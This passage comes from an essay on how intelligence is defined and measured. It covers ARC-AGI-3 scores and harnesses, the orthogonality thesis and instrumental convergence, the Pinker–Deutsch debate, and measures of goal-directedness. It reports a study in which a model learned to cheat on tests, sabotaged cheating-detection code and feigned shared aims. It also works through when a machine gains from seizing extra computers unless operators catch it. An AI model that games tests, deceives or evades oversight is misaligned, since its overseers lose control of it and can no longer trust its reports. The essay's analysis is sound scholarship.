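Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The nonprofit ARC Prize now runs its successors. In the first two versions, the test-taker saw a few coloured grids before and after a change, and had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third version, ARC-AGI-3, as the first major change of format, because it replaces static puzzles with games.

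Each game starts without instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. In an early edition, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game had eight to ten levels, and every new level introduced new mechanics. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers try to rely only on basic notions everyone has, such as what an object is, so that wide reading gives no advantage.

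The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Actions are a rough measure of experience in Chollet's sense, because each one gives the player some information about the game.

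ARC Prize also reports that people can solve every game, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of human play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the two claims are compatible, since different people can get stuck on different games.

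When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%. The table shows this result and later ones. The public games are open to anyone, and ARC Prize holds back the semi-private ones for testing.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Semi-private | Official, at launch | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official, July | 13.3% |
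| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own, July | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard, September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter, September | 99.9% |

### Whose score is it?

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To play a game, it needs a harness, which is software that describes the screen to the model, passes its moves to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input.

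OpenAI looked into the official harness after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The model wrote out private reasoning before each move, but the harness discarded it afterwards, leaving the model with only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score roughly tripled.

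ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was 34 points higher than the same model scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in its own coverage, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol.

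Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. But as ARC Prize describes it, the adapter keeps and condenses the model's own reasoning rather than giving it hints about the games. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The test with the adapter is therefore arguably the fairer of the two for comparing the model with people.

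The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also tests whether a model can identify what will be worth remembering. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. With either harness, the score measures the model and harness together. Chollet's definitions support this view, because his intelligent system includes the state it carries from one step to the next, and a harness that deletes the model's reasoning deletes part of that state.

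The adapter result is impressive by both Chollet's standard and the usual one. At its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's methods also look like novel means in Pinker's sense. It invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. In a separate test that let it write code, it started the maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It seems unlikely that it memorised these solutions if it had never seen the games. The failures of small models on recombined letter puzzles are therefore a poor guide to what the largest systems can do.

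The action count starts at the first move of the game, though, so it leaves out any practice a model had on similar games during training, which Chollet's definition would count. If a company trained its model on thousands of small grid games, some of the model's skill would come from that practice, as Chollet warned, and the score wouldn't show it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that benchmarks of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

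### Pinker's wording beside the two measures

Pinker's 2022 wording, "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", is very close to Legg and Hutter's summary. They also agree that luck isn't intelligence. Pinker excludes the lottery winner, and Legg and Hutter describe a dim player who survives a deadly game because he missed an obvious pattern. Their score uses expected reward over many environments, so one lucky escape adds very little. In both frameworks, the goal comes from outside the agent's reasoning, and in Legg and Hutter's it comes through the reward.

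Pinker requires a system to reach its goal by computing with information, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula would give a giant lookup table the same score as a thinker that made the same moves. The formula also gives every agent a single number, while Pinker rejects any single scale of intelligence.

Chollet's definition is closer to the 2018 wording, which includes "novel means". His skill program is a means that the system produces for a task it wasn't prepared for, and the system gets no credit for means its engineers supplied. He also takes the goal as given and doesn't explain why a system would pursue it. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, however, the player has to discover the goal. That fits Pinker's view that working out what somebody wants is part of intelligence.

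Chollet's measure also helps with the cardiologist who recognises a heart condition at a glance, because it treats her quick diagnosis as skill and her intelligence as whatever allowed her to acquire that skill efficiently. Pinker's definition doesn't account for how much learning was needed. A program that found a new proof after ten million failed attempts would satisfy it as well as a student who found the same proof in an afternoon. On Chollet's measure, the student would score far higher if both had started with the same knowledge.

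## Whether goals come from outside intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's both start from a goal that somebody has already chosen and measure what a system does about it. Pinker has an argument that this is the right place to start, because intelligence can't supply the goal. It runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal.
2. Reasoning can reveal facts and means, but it can't by itself make anyone want anything.
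3. A goal is therefore neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and it has to come from somewhere other than intelligence.
4. People want power and wealth because natural selection built those wants into them.
5. Machines come from engineers and not from natural selection, so a smart machine need not want power.

"Need not" is weaker than "will not", and much of the dispute is about how far apart the two are.

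### Hume on reason and desire

The claim about reasoning comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act. His example is a merchant adding up his accounts with somebody. The merchant does the sum only because he wants to pay his debt and go to market, and he would be indifferent to the total if he wanted neither.

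Hume also argued more generally that reason can't find a mistake in a passion, his word for any desire or emotion. Reason finds mistakes by comparing ideas with the things they represent. A belief represents something, so it can be true or false, but a passion doesn't represent anything. When he is angry, Hume says, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does.

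Hume allows us to call a desire unreasonable in two cases. The desire may rest on a false belief, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there, or the person may choose means that won't work. In both cases the fault lies in the belief. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, I stop wanting it. But if someone has all the facts right, Hume holds that his desires are not contrary to reason, even if he prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

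Most people feel that reason does more than this. Hume's explanation is that some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. If he is right, even a very clever machine might not conclude that it ought to be kind.

Pinker adopts this view. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he calls what you want and how to get it "two logically independent questions". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces the same habit of thought back to Aristotle, who held that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. It is also built into the modern theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s. Their theory requires only that preferences be consistent, so it allows a consistent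 preference for paper clips over people. It rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, because someone with those preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink he started with and less money.

The step about natural selection is shakier. It explains where human ambition came from, but it doesn't show that ambition has no other source.

### Bostrom's opposite lesson

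Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the separation of intelligence from goals the orthogonality thesis, the name most people in the field now know it by. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point is a possible agent.

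Some goals and levels of intelligence may not go together. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, a system's goals can be as strange as you like. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paper clips as possible.

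Bostrom's reasons are often very close to Pinker's. He says even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps its reputation, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

Hume's ideas can support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't think it depends on them. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he leaves open whether a fully rational agent would have to want certain things. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still be extremely intelligent. He could, for example, plan skilfully to have painful dental work done on Tuesdays.

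Bostrom and Pinker agree that intelligence and goals are separate, but they draw different conclusions from this. Pinker concludes that a very intelligent machine need not be a tyrant. Bostrom concludes that it need not be kind, curious or wise either, and that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. If intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, both conclusions follow, and knowing that a machine is intelligent tells us very little about whether to fear it.

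*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for moving from the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible to the claim that one is likely. The criticism is reasonable, and it also applies to Pinker if he moves from saying that an intelligent machine need not want power to saying that it probably won't. Both sides need a further argument about how people will build these machines, or about what follows from having any goal at all.

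### Power as a means

An agent with a goal has reasons to pursue other, instrumental goals that help it reach the first. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answered that it would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. A later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives some of the reasons. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Systems like this may also have a reason to copy themselves, so that losing one copy matters less.

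Nobody in this story gave the robot a wish for money or survival. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Russell's remark about survival, that a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to stay in existence, keep their final goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gather resources. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it can keep recounting them to be surer that there are 32. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring the resources to do so.

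The instrumental argument is consistent with Hume's view that a desire spreads from its object to whatever would bring that object about, and that reasoning finds the connection. It is also compatible with most of Pinker's argument, since one goal still comes from outside and intelligence works out the rest. But it weakens his reassuring conclusion, because a machine can seek power as a means to its goal without loving power as primates do.

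But Hume also held that a desire for a means disappears once we learn that the means won't work. Whether a machine has reason to seize anything therefore depends on its situation. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of reaching its goal if it sticks to the computer it was given, and a 70% chance if it takes over some others. If its operators catch it, they switch it off and the chance drops to zero. If p is the probability that they catch it, taking the computers gives it a chance of 0.7 × (1 − p), which is higher than 0.6 only if p is below one in seven, or about 14%. If its operators are careful enough to keep p above that, the machine leaves the other computers alone, but a machine with the same goal that is better at hiding takes them.

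Bostrom accepts that an agent may have little reason to expand if it lacks easy ways of gathering resources or faces rivals as strong as itself. Omohundro also makes his "drives" conditional, defining them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Pinker has two replies to stories of this kind. The first is that a machine can't get far without people to build its processors and keep it supplied with power. Without their help, he says, it is an "impotent brain in a vat". This is a fair point about the machine's circumstances, but it gets weaker as people hand over more of the work. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his second reply, that a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge.

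That answers the worry about a paper-clip maximizer, but extra computing power is as useful to a machine with forty goals as to a machine with one. To stop a machine from taking it, the machine's goals have to include something that outweighs the gain, such as caring whether people have given permission. Pinker may be right that engineers will build in such goals. If so, the machine is safe because of what the engineers did, not because goals lie outside intelligence.

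### Can a creative machine be obedient?

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who helped to found quantum computing, disputes that goals are separate from intelligence. He and Pinker argued about this on Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch expects that a true AGI would be a person with rights, that forcing it to work for us would be slavery, and that the likely outcome would be a slave revolt. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave if, as Hume thought, its values were separate from its abilities. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call such a computer general, and that if we want a machine to be creative, "then it can't be obedient".

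Deutsch argues that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Suppose that in 1900 somebody had built a machine to work out how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. Part of the answer lay in the uranium atom, which scientists had hardly begun to explore. If the machine's makers had prevented it from thinking about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that sooner or later the solution to a problem will lie outside any boundary we draw beforehand.

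Pinker replied that he could see why such a machine would have no constraints on its knowledge, but not why it would have none on its goals. He meant "goal" only in the sense that a thermostat has one. Deutsch said that a thermostat isn't creative, whereas a creative system in 1900 would have had to decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy, and it would have needed values it could change to do so. Otherwise it would exhaust whatever its original values allowed and get stuck.

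Pinker's argument is stronger than Deutsch's, at least on Deutsch's own example. Steam and solar energy are means of making electricity. A machine could change which one it pursues every week, and even revise its standards for what makes a line of research promising, while still trying to make electricity. AlphaEvolve did something like this on a small scale, since its engineers fixed the target but left the method open.

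Deutsch's case is stronger when the problem itself is the wrong one to solve. People often start on one problem and find that they should have been working on another, and a machine that couldn't point this out would be a worse researcher. But the deeper aim usually stays the same. If we ask a machine for faster horses and it proposes a railway, it has revised our request to serve the purpose we wanted the horses for. To show that creativity and obedience are incompatible, Deutsch would need a case in which no deeper aim stays fixed, and he doesn't give one. He could deny that a system with a fixed aim is really creative, but that would make his claim nearly true by definition.

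Pinker added that if Deutsch were right, we would have to let our machines run amok in the hope that they found better cures. Deutsch disagreed. He thinks we already know how to live with creative beings whose values can change, because we bring up children, and that we should give an AGI the means to join society as a person.

### Goals that nobody chose

Nobody programs drives into a large language model in the way Pinker described to Deutsch. He said that a machine set to find a new melody or a new cure wouldn't want to get up and walk around "unless we programmed that exploratory drive into it". With a language model, engineers set up a training process that scores what the model does and adjusts its numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They choose how to score the behaviour, but they don't write down the tendencies that result, and often they don't know what those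 tendencies are.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed how far the results of training can differ from what was intended. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early so that the test records a pass. They then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew allowed this kind of cheating. The training rewarded passing the tests, and the model learned to cheat.

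The team then looked for behaviour that the training had never rewarded. When they had the model work on software for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to share its makers' aims in about half of its responses. In another version of the experiment, the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, so the tendencies it picked up from cheating depended on what the instructions had said about it.

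The percentages don't measure how often ordinary models do this, since the team supplied the documents about cheating and picked tasks that made it easy. It is hard to say without other kinds of measurement whether the sabotage shows a goal or something more like a habit of playing the villain. Still, nobody asked for the sabotage, and it had never earned a higher score. Outside such experiments, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the agents in July's Hugging Face breach were driven mainly by understanding how their test was scored.

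Pinker could reply that these tendencies came from outside the model's intelligence, because training put them there. That is true, and it preserves the principle that being smart is not the same as wanting something. But it makes his contrast between evolution and engineering much less comforting. Like natural selection, training keeps whatever works rather than specifying goals, and on Pinker's own account natural selection left our species wanting to dominate rivals. Training doesn't make models compete for food and mates, so there's no reason to expect it to produce the same wants, but we can't infer a model's goals from its designers' intentions.

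### Choosing among conflicting goals

Pinker holds both that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that choosing well among conflicting goals "is intelligence". Whether the two statements are consistent depends on where the goals' weights come from.

Suppose the machine in Pinker's dam example can either keep the water level exactly right and flood 200 houses, or let the level drift by a metre and flood none. Which is better depends on how much a metre of drift matters compared with flooded houses. If the machine's makers have specified those relative weights, comparing the options is a calculation, and doing it well is plainly part of intelligence. Pinker's two statements are then consistent, since the goals and their weights come from outside and the machine uses intelligence to find the action that best satisfies them.

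If nobody has supplied the exchange rate, the machine can't work it out through intelligence alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires only that the machine use the same rate consistently, and a machine that consistently gave houses a weight of zero would meet that requirement. Pinker accepts this, and told Russell that the theory doesn't address whether other people's happiness should count among our goals.

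Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to knowingly prefer a smaller good to a greater one. On his account, a person resists temptation when a calm passion is stronger than a violent one, not when reason overcomes passion. Pinker treats balancing goals as a job for intelligence, so he gives intelligence a larger role than Hume gave reason.

Pinker says that interpreting what a speaker meant is part of intelligence too, but his own distinction between being smart and wanting something causes him more trouble here. A machine can understand what people want without wanting to give it to them. A more intelligent machine wouldn't flood the town by misunderstanding the order, but it could understand perfectly well that its operators didn't want a flood and cause one anyway, because its goal was the water level and not their wishes.

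The two statements are consistent only if the second means that an intelligent machine can work out what we meant. If intelligence also guaranteed that the machine would act on what we meant, at least one goal would come with intelligence. Engineers therefore still have to make the machine act on what it works out, and even competent engineers could fail at that, which makes the second statement less reassuring than Pinker intends.

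### Would a superintelligence think better of its goals?

Müller and Cannon think the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and people couldn't control it. Its second premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It concludes that superintelligent AI could wipe us out. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence. Superintelligence, as people usually define it, requires what they call general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal.

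General intelligence, as Müller and Cannon see it, includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program with purely instrumental intelligence considers nothing outside the game, which is why programs that play far better than any person haven't threatened anybody. Such a program would have to think about its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology to become dangerous in the way Omohundro describes. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think that broadly wouldn't also think about its goals.

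Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. People who fear AI expect it to have thoughts like "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but nobody seems to expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

If they are right, Pinker's claim that goals come from outside intelligence also has a problem. It would hold for the narrow skill of finding means, but not for the broader intelligence that people have.

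In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already holds, because it has no other standard. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paper clips each choice leads to, so it would usually keep its original goal.

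There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paper clip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paper clips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The first machine agrees at once because the deal leads to more paper clips.

Häggström says the Go player can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the thought is false, so the machine rejects it. Greater intelligence makes false beliefs less likely, which is also why a superintelligence wouldn't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If the thought is about suffering instead, the machine can accept it as true and act no differently, because it doesn't care about suffering.

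Häggström sees one way that intelligence could determine an agent's goals. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel an agent to act on them. He is sceptical, but he admits that his defence of the opposite view is slightly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paper clips, which is part of what is in dispute. A superintelligence that acted on moral truths might still be dangerous to us. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might convert our bodies into something better at feeling it.

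Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals. Russell raised this puzzle in 2020. An agent that expects a process to change its objectives should expect to fail at its present ones, so it has no obvious reason to start the process. Yet none of us has the preferences we were born with. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, though they don't much like children at the time. Häggström's explanation is that people are confused about their final goals, if they have any.

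He concedes a lot with that explanation. His argument works for an agent that has a definite final goal and consults it, like the General Problem Solver with its description of the desired object. A model that has picked up a jumble of tendencies in training may have no clearer goals than we do. Reflection might then change what it pursues, though we can't tell by reasoning alone whether the change would be for the better.

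Pinker sees some reason for optimism. He told Russell that reasoning doesn't supply moral goals by itself, but that it doesn't take much to get from reasoning to morality. If I need to persuade other people to treat me well, I can't argue that only my interests count because I am me, since everyone else can say the same. That pushes anyone who has to bargain with others towards something like the Golden Rule. But the argument depends on the need to bargain, so it would give a machine a reason to follow such a rule only if the machine relied on people's cooperation.

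## Pursuing a goal, being capable and being intelligent

People who dispute where goals come from assume that we can tell when a system has one. Pinker's definition of intelligence relies on the same assumption and makes it easy to confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. A thermostat arguably has a goal, but nobody thinks it is clever. An unintelligent person with a lot of money can get a great deal done, and a system that only answers questions may be brilliant without pursuing any goal beyond answering them.

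### When does a system have a goal?

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances. With the physical stance, you reason from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but you need the physical stance to predict what it will do if it is pumped full of liquid helium.

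When you take the intentional stance toward something, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

We use the intentional stance on one another all the time. Dennett points out that it also works on a chess computer, which won't take your knight because it "knows" it would lose a rook, and on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. He argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in quantity, really has beliefs and desires. A decade earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

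The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this view to fill a gap in an older definition by John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton objected that this gives no way to recognise a goal, as Matuschak recounts in *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 post. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a summary of Sutton's 2020 paper, mkschleg explains his proposal that we should credit a system with a goal when we understand it better by looking at what it brings about than at how it works inside. For example, someone living in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about the sensor and the switch.

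This seems to mean that the thermostat has a goal for one visitor to the hallway and not for the other. A well-known objection extends the point to humans. Martians clever enough to predict everything we do from physics alone would never need to treat us as having goals, so our goals would seem to exist only for less clever observers. *The intentional stance*, a page from Lancaster University, gives the reply that the Martians would be missing objective patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance can describe. For example, a woman who needs to reach the airport might call a taxi, ask a neighbour for a lift or run for the bus. These actions have almost nothing in common physically, and a Martian who tracked only her molecules wouldn't notice that they all get her to the airport.

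The reply works much better for people than for thermostats. If you know that a thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it, you gain very little by adding that it wants the room to be warm. Saying that a chess computer wants to win is far more useful, because hardly anyone could predict its moves by following its program step by step. It therefore seems best to treat having a goal as a matter of degree, with the thermostat having one only in a very weak sense.

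Pinker counts the thermostat too, but because it works to close the gap between the current state and a goal state, not because of how we predict it. The two accounts differ on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Thinking of it this way helped the electrician work out how to protect a water pump. But lightning doesn't compare its state with anything, so by Pinker's account it has no goal.

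Neither account requires much intelligence. The intentional stance would work well even on Block's lookup machine, which always replies as a sensible person would, although it does no reasoning.

### What ten billion dollars buys

In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Muehlhauser imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. The money would make him far better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, which is how Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence. But he doubts that we would call him more intelligent, since he would have gained only capability.

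His remedy is to take an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains and divide it by the resources it uses. If two people furnish identical flats, one for £1,000 and the other for £50,000, the first scores higher, even though both got what they wanted.

But the division can't be taken too literally. Suppose a medical researcher finds two cures on a budget of a million dollars, then twenty more on a budget of ten billion. Her results have gone up tenfold and her spending ten-thousandfold, so her score has fallen by a factor of a thousand. It fell because the easy cures came first and extra money buys less and less, not because she became less intelligent. A fairer way to compare two researchers is to give them the same budget and see who finds more.

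That raises the question of which resources to count. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who includes time among the limited resources that intelligence uses well. Suppose one program solves a problem in an hour on a single chip, and another solves it in a minute on a thousand chips. The first uses less computation (60 chip-minutes against 1,000), but the second takes less time. We can't say which is more efficient overall without deciding how to weigh time against computation, and the concept of intelligence doesn't determine that.

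A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* objected that even what counts as a resource depends on the agent's ultimate goal, because something is a resource for you only if you could have spent it on something else you want. For example, you give up nothing by using an hour that you would otherwise have wasted.

Stored knowledge is even harder to count as a resource. A machine doesn't use it up, but someone had to gather it. If a language model answers a medical question partly because it has absorbed thousands of textbooks, we could treat the textbooks as a resource it uses or as part of its mind. Chollet would count the knowledge the model started with against it, but Legg and Hutter wouldn't. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* avoids this problem by looking at how a system's behaviour changes as its experience grows, rather than at how much it can do.

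People can also be very capable for reasons that have little to do with their intelligence. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president, for example, is powerful because millions of people regard the government as legitimate, rather than because he is smarter than they are.

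Equally, a very intelligent system may be able to do little. Muehlhauser remarks that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would be helpless if we dropped it in a lake or expected it to find its own electricity. He means this to show that Watson lacks the broad intelligence people have, but it is a poor test of that, because a mathematician who couldn't move would be helpless in a lake too. Watson's inability to take on other intellectual tasks is better evidence of its narrowness, since lacking a body doesn't explain it.

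In their dialogue with Walker, Pinker and Deutsch agree on another limit of this kind. Pinker says that knowledge has to come from exploring the world, and that the world limits how fast this can happen. A machine might think of a promising drug in a second, but it would still have to wait for the clinical trial. Deutsch adds that a machine trying to improve its own hardware would also have to do experiments, however fast it thought.

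### Intelligence that pursues nothing

Pinker defines intelligence as an ability, and a system can have an ability without using it. A navigation program has the ability to plan routes even when nobody has typed in a destination.

A language model that only answers questions may, when asked for a proof, find one that isn't in any book. It then stops, without checking whether the proof was useful or starting on the next theorem. Pinker told Deutsch that we would be best off building AIs "as tools rather than as agents or rivals", and a system like this is close to what Pinker has in mind.

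Goal-directedness is how far a system uses the capabilities it has in pursuit of a given goal, so it always depends on which goal we ask about. It is fair to say that the model pursues the goal of answering the question well, and the intentional stance may be the best way to predict it while it is writing the proof. The model can be strongly directed towards giving a good answer and not at all towards getting the theorem published. The table concerns goals that take more than a single reply.

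| | Low intelligence | High intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly goal-directed | A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees | An AI agent that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and keeps playing until it wins |
| Weakly goal-directed | A marble that rolls around a bowl | A language model that solves a new puzzle when asked and then stops |

A programmer can easily move the language model up a row by putting it in a harness that carries out each step it proposes and then prompts it for the next. The model's parameters haven't changed, and it is no more intelligent than before, but the whole system now pursues a goal over hundreds of steps.

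A gifted student who makes no effort on an exam belongs in the same category as the question-answering model. From her low grade alone, we can't tell whether she lacked the ability or didn't try, and the same problem arises when an AI system gets a low score on a benchmark.

### A mouse, some cheese and a formula

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a measure. They call a system goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a goal.

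Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it heads towards it 80% of the time. The calculation goes like this:

1. Express the supposed goal as a number for each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the behaviour that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so this is called the maximum-entropy behaviour. It builds in the goal and the level of success and assumes nothing else about the mouse.
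3. Pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8.
4. Score its predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse actually did, and subtract the score that a blind 50–50 guess would get.

For this mouse, the result is:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the avoiding mouse's score would distinguish the two.

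By this measure, a thermostat that works perfectly can score 0.69 for each decision to switch the heating on or off. A chess program with thirty legal moves could score up to ln 30, or about 3.4, for one move. This fits the idea that the thermostat has a goal only in a weak sense, because a choice between two options can give little evidence of a goal.

If we don't know a system's goal, we can try many possible goals and keep the one that best predicts what the system does. But we can always find a goal that fits, because we can say that the system's goal was to do whatever it reliably does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. We have to choose which outcomes to look at, and if we leave out the one the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low.

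A more basic limitation is that the measure doesn't separate how strongly an agent pursues a goal from how capable it is. A mouse that misses the cheese a fifth of the time because it has a poor sense of smell scores 0.19, and so does one that misses it just as often because it isn't very hungry.

### Could the model have done better?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two mice. They compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved if it had used all the relevant abilities it had:

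goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The team tested this in four tasks with simulated wooden blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The models could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy, typically off by about 10%, so a careful model would measure several times and average the results.

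| Task | What the model had to do | Skills the team tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
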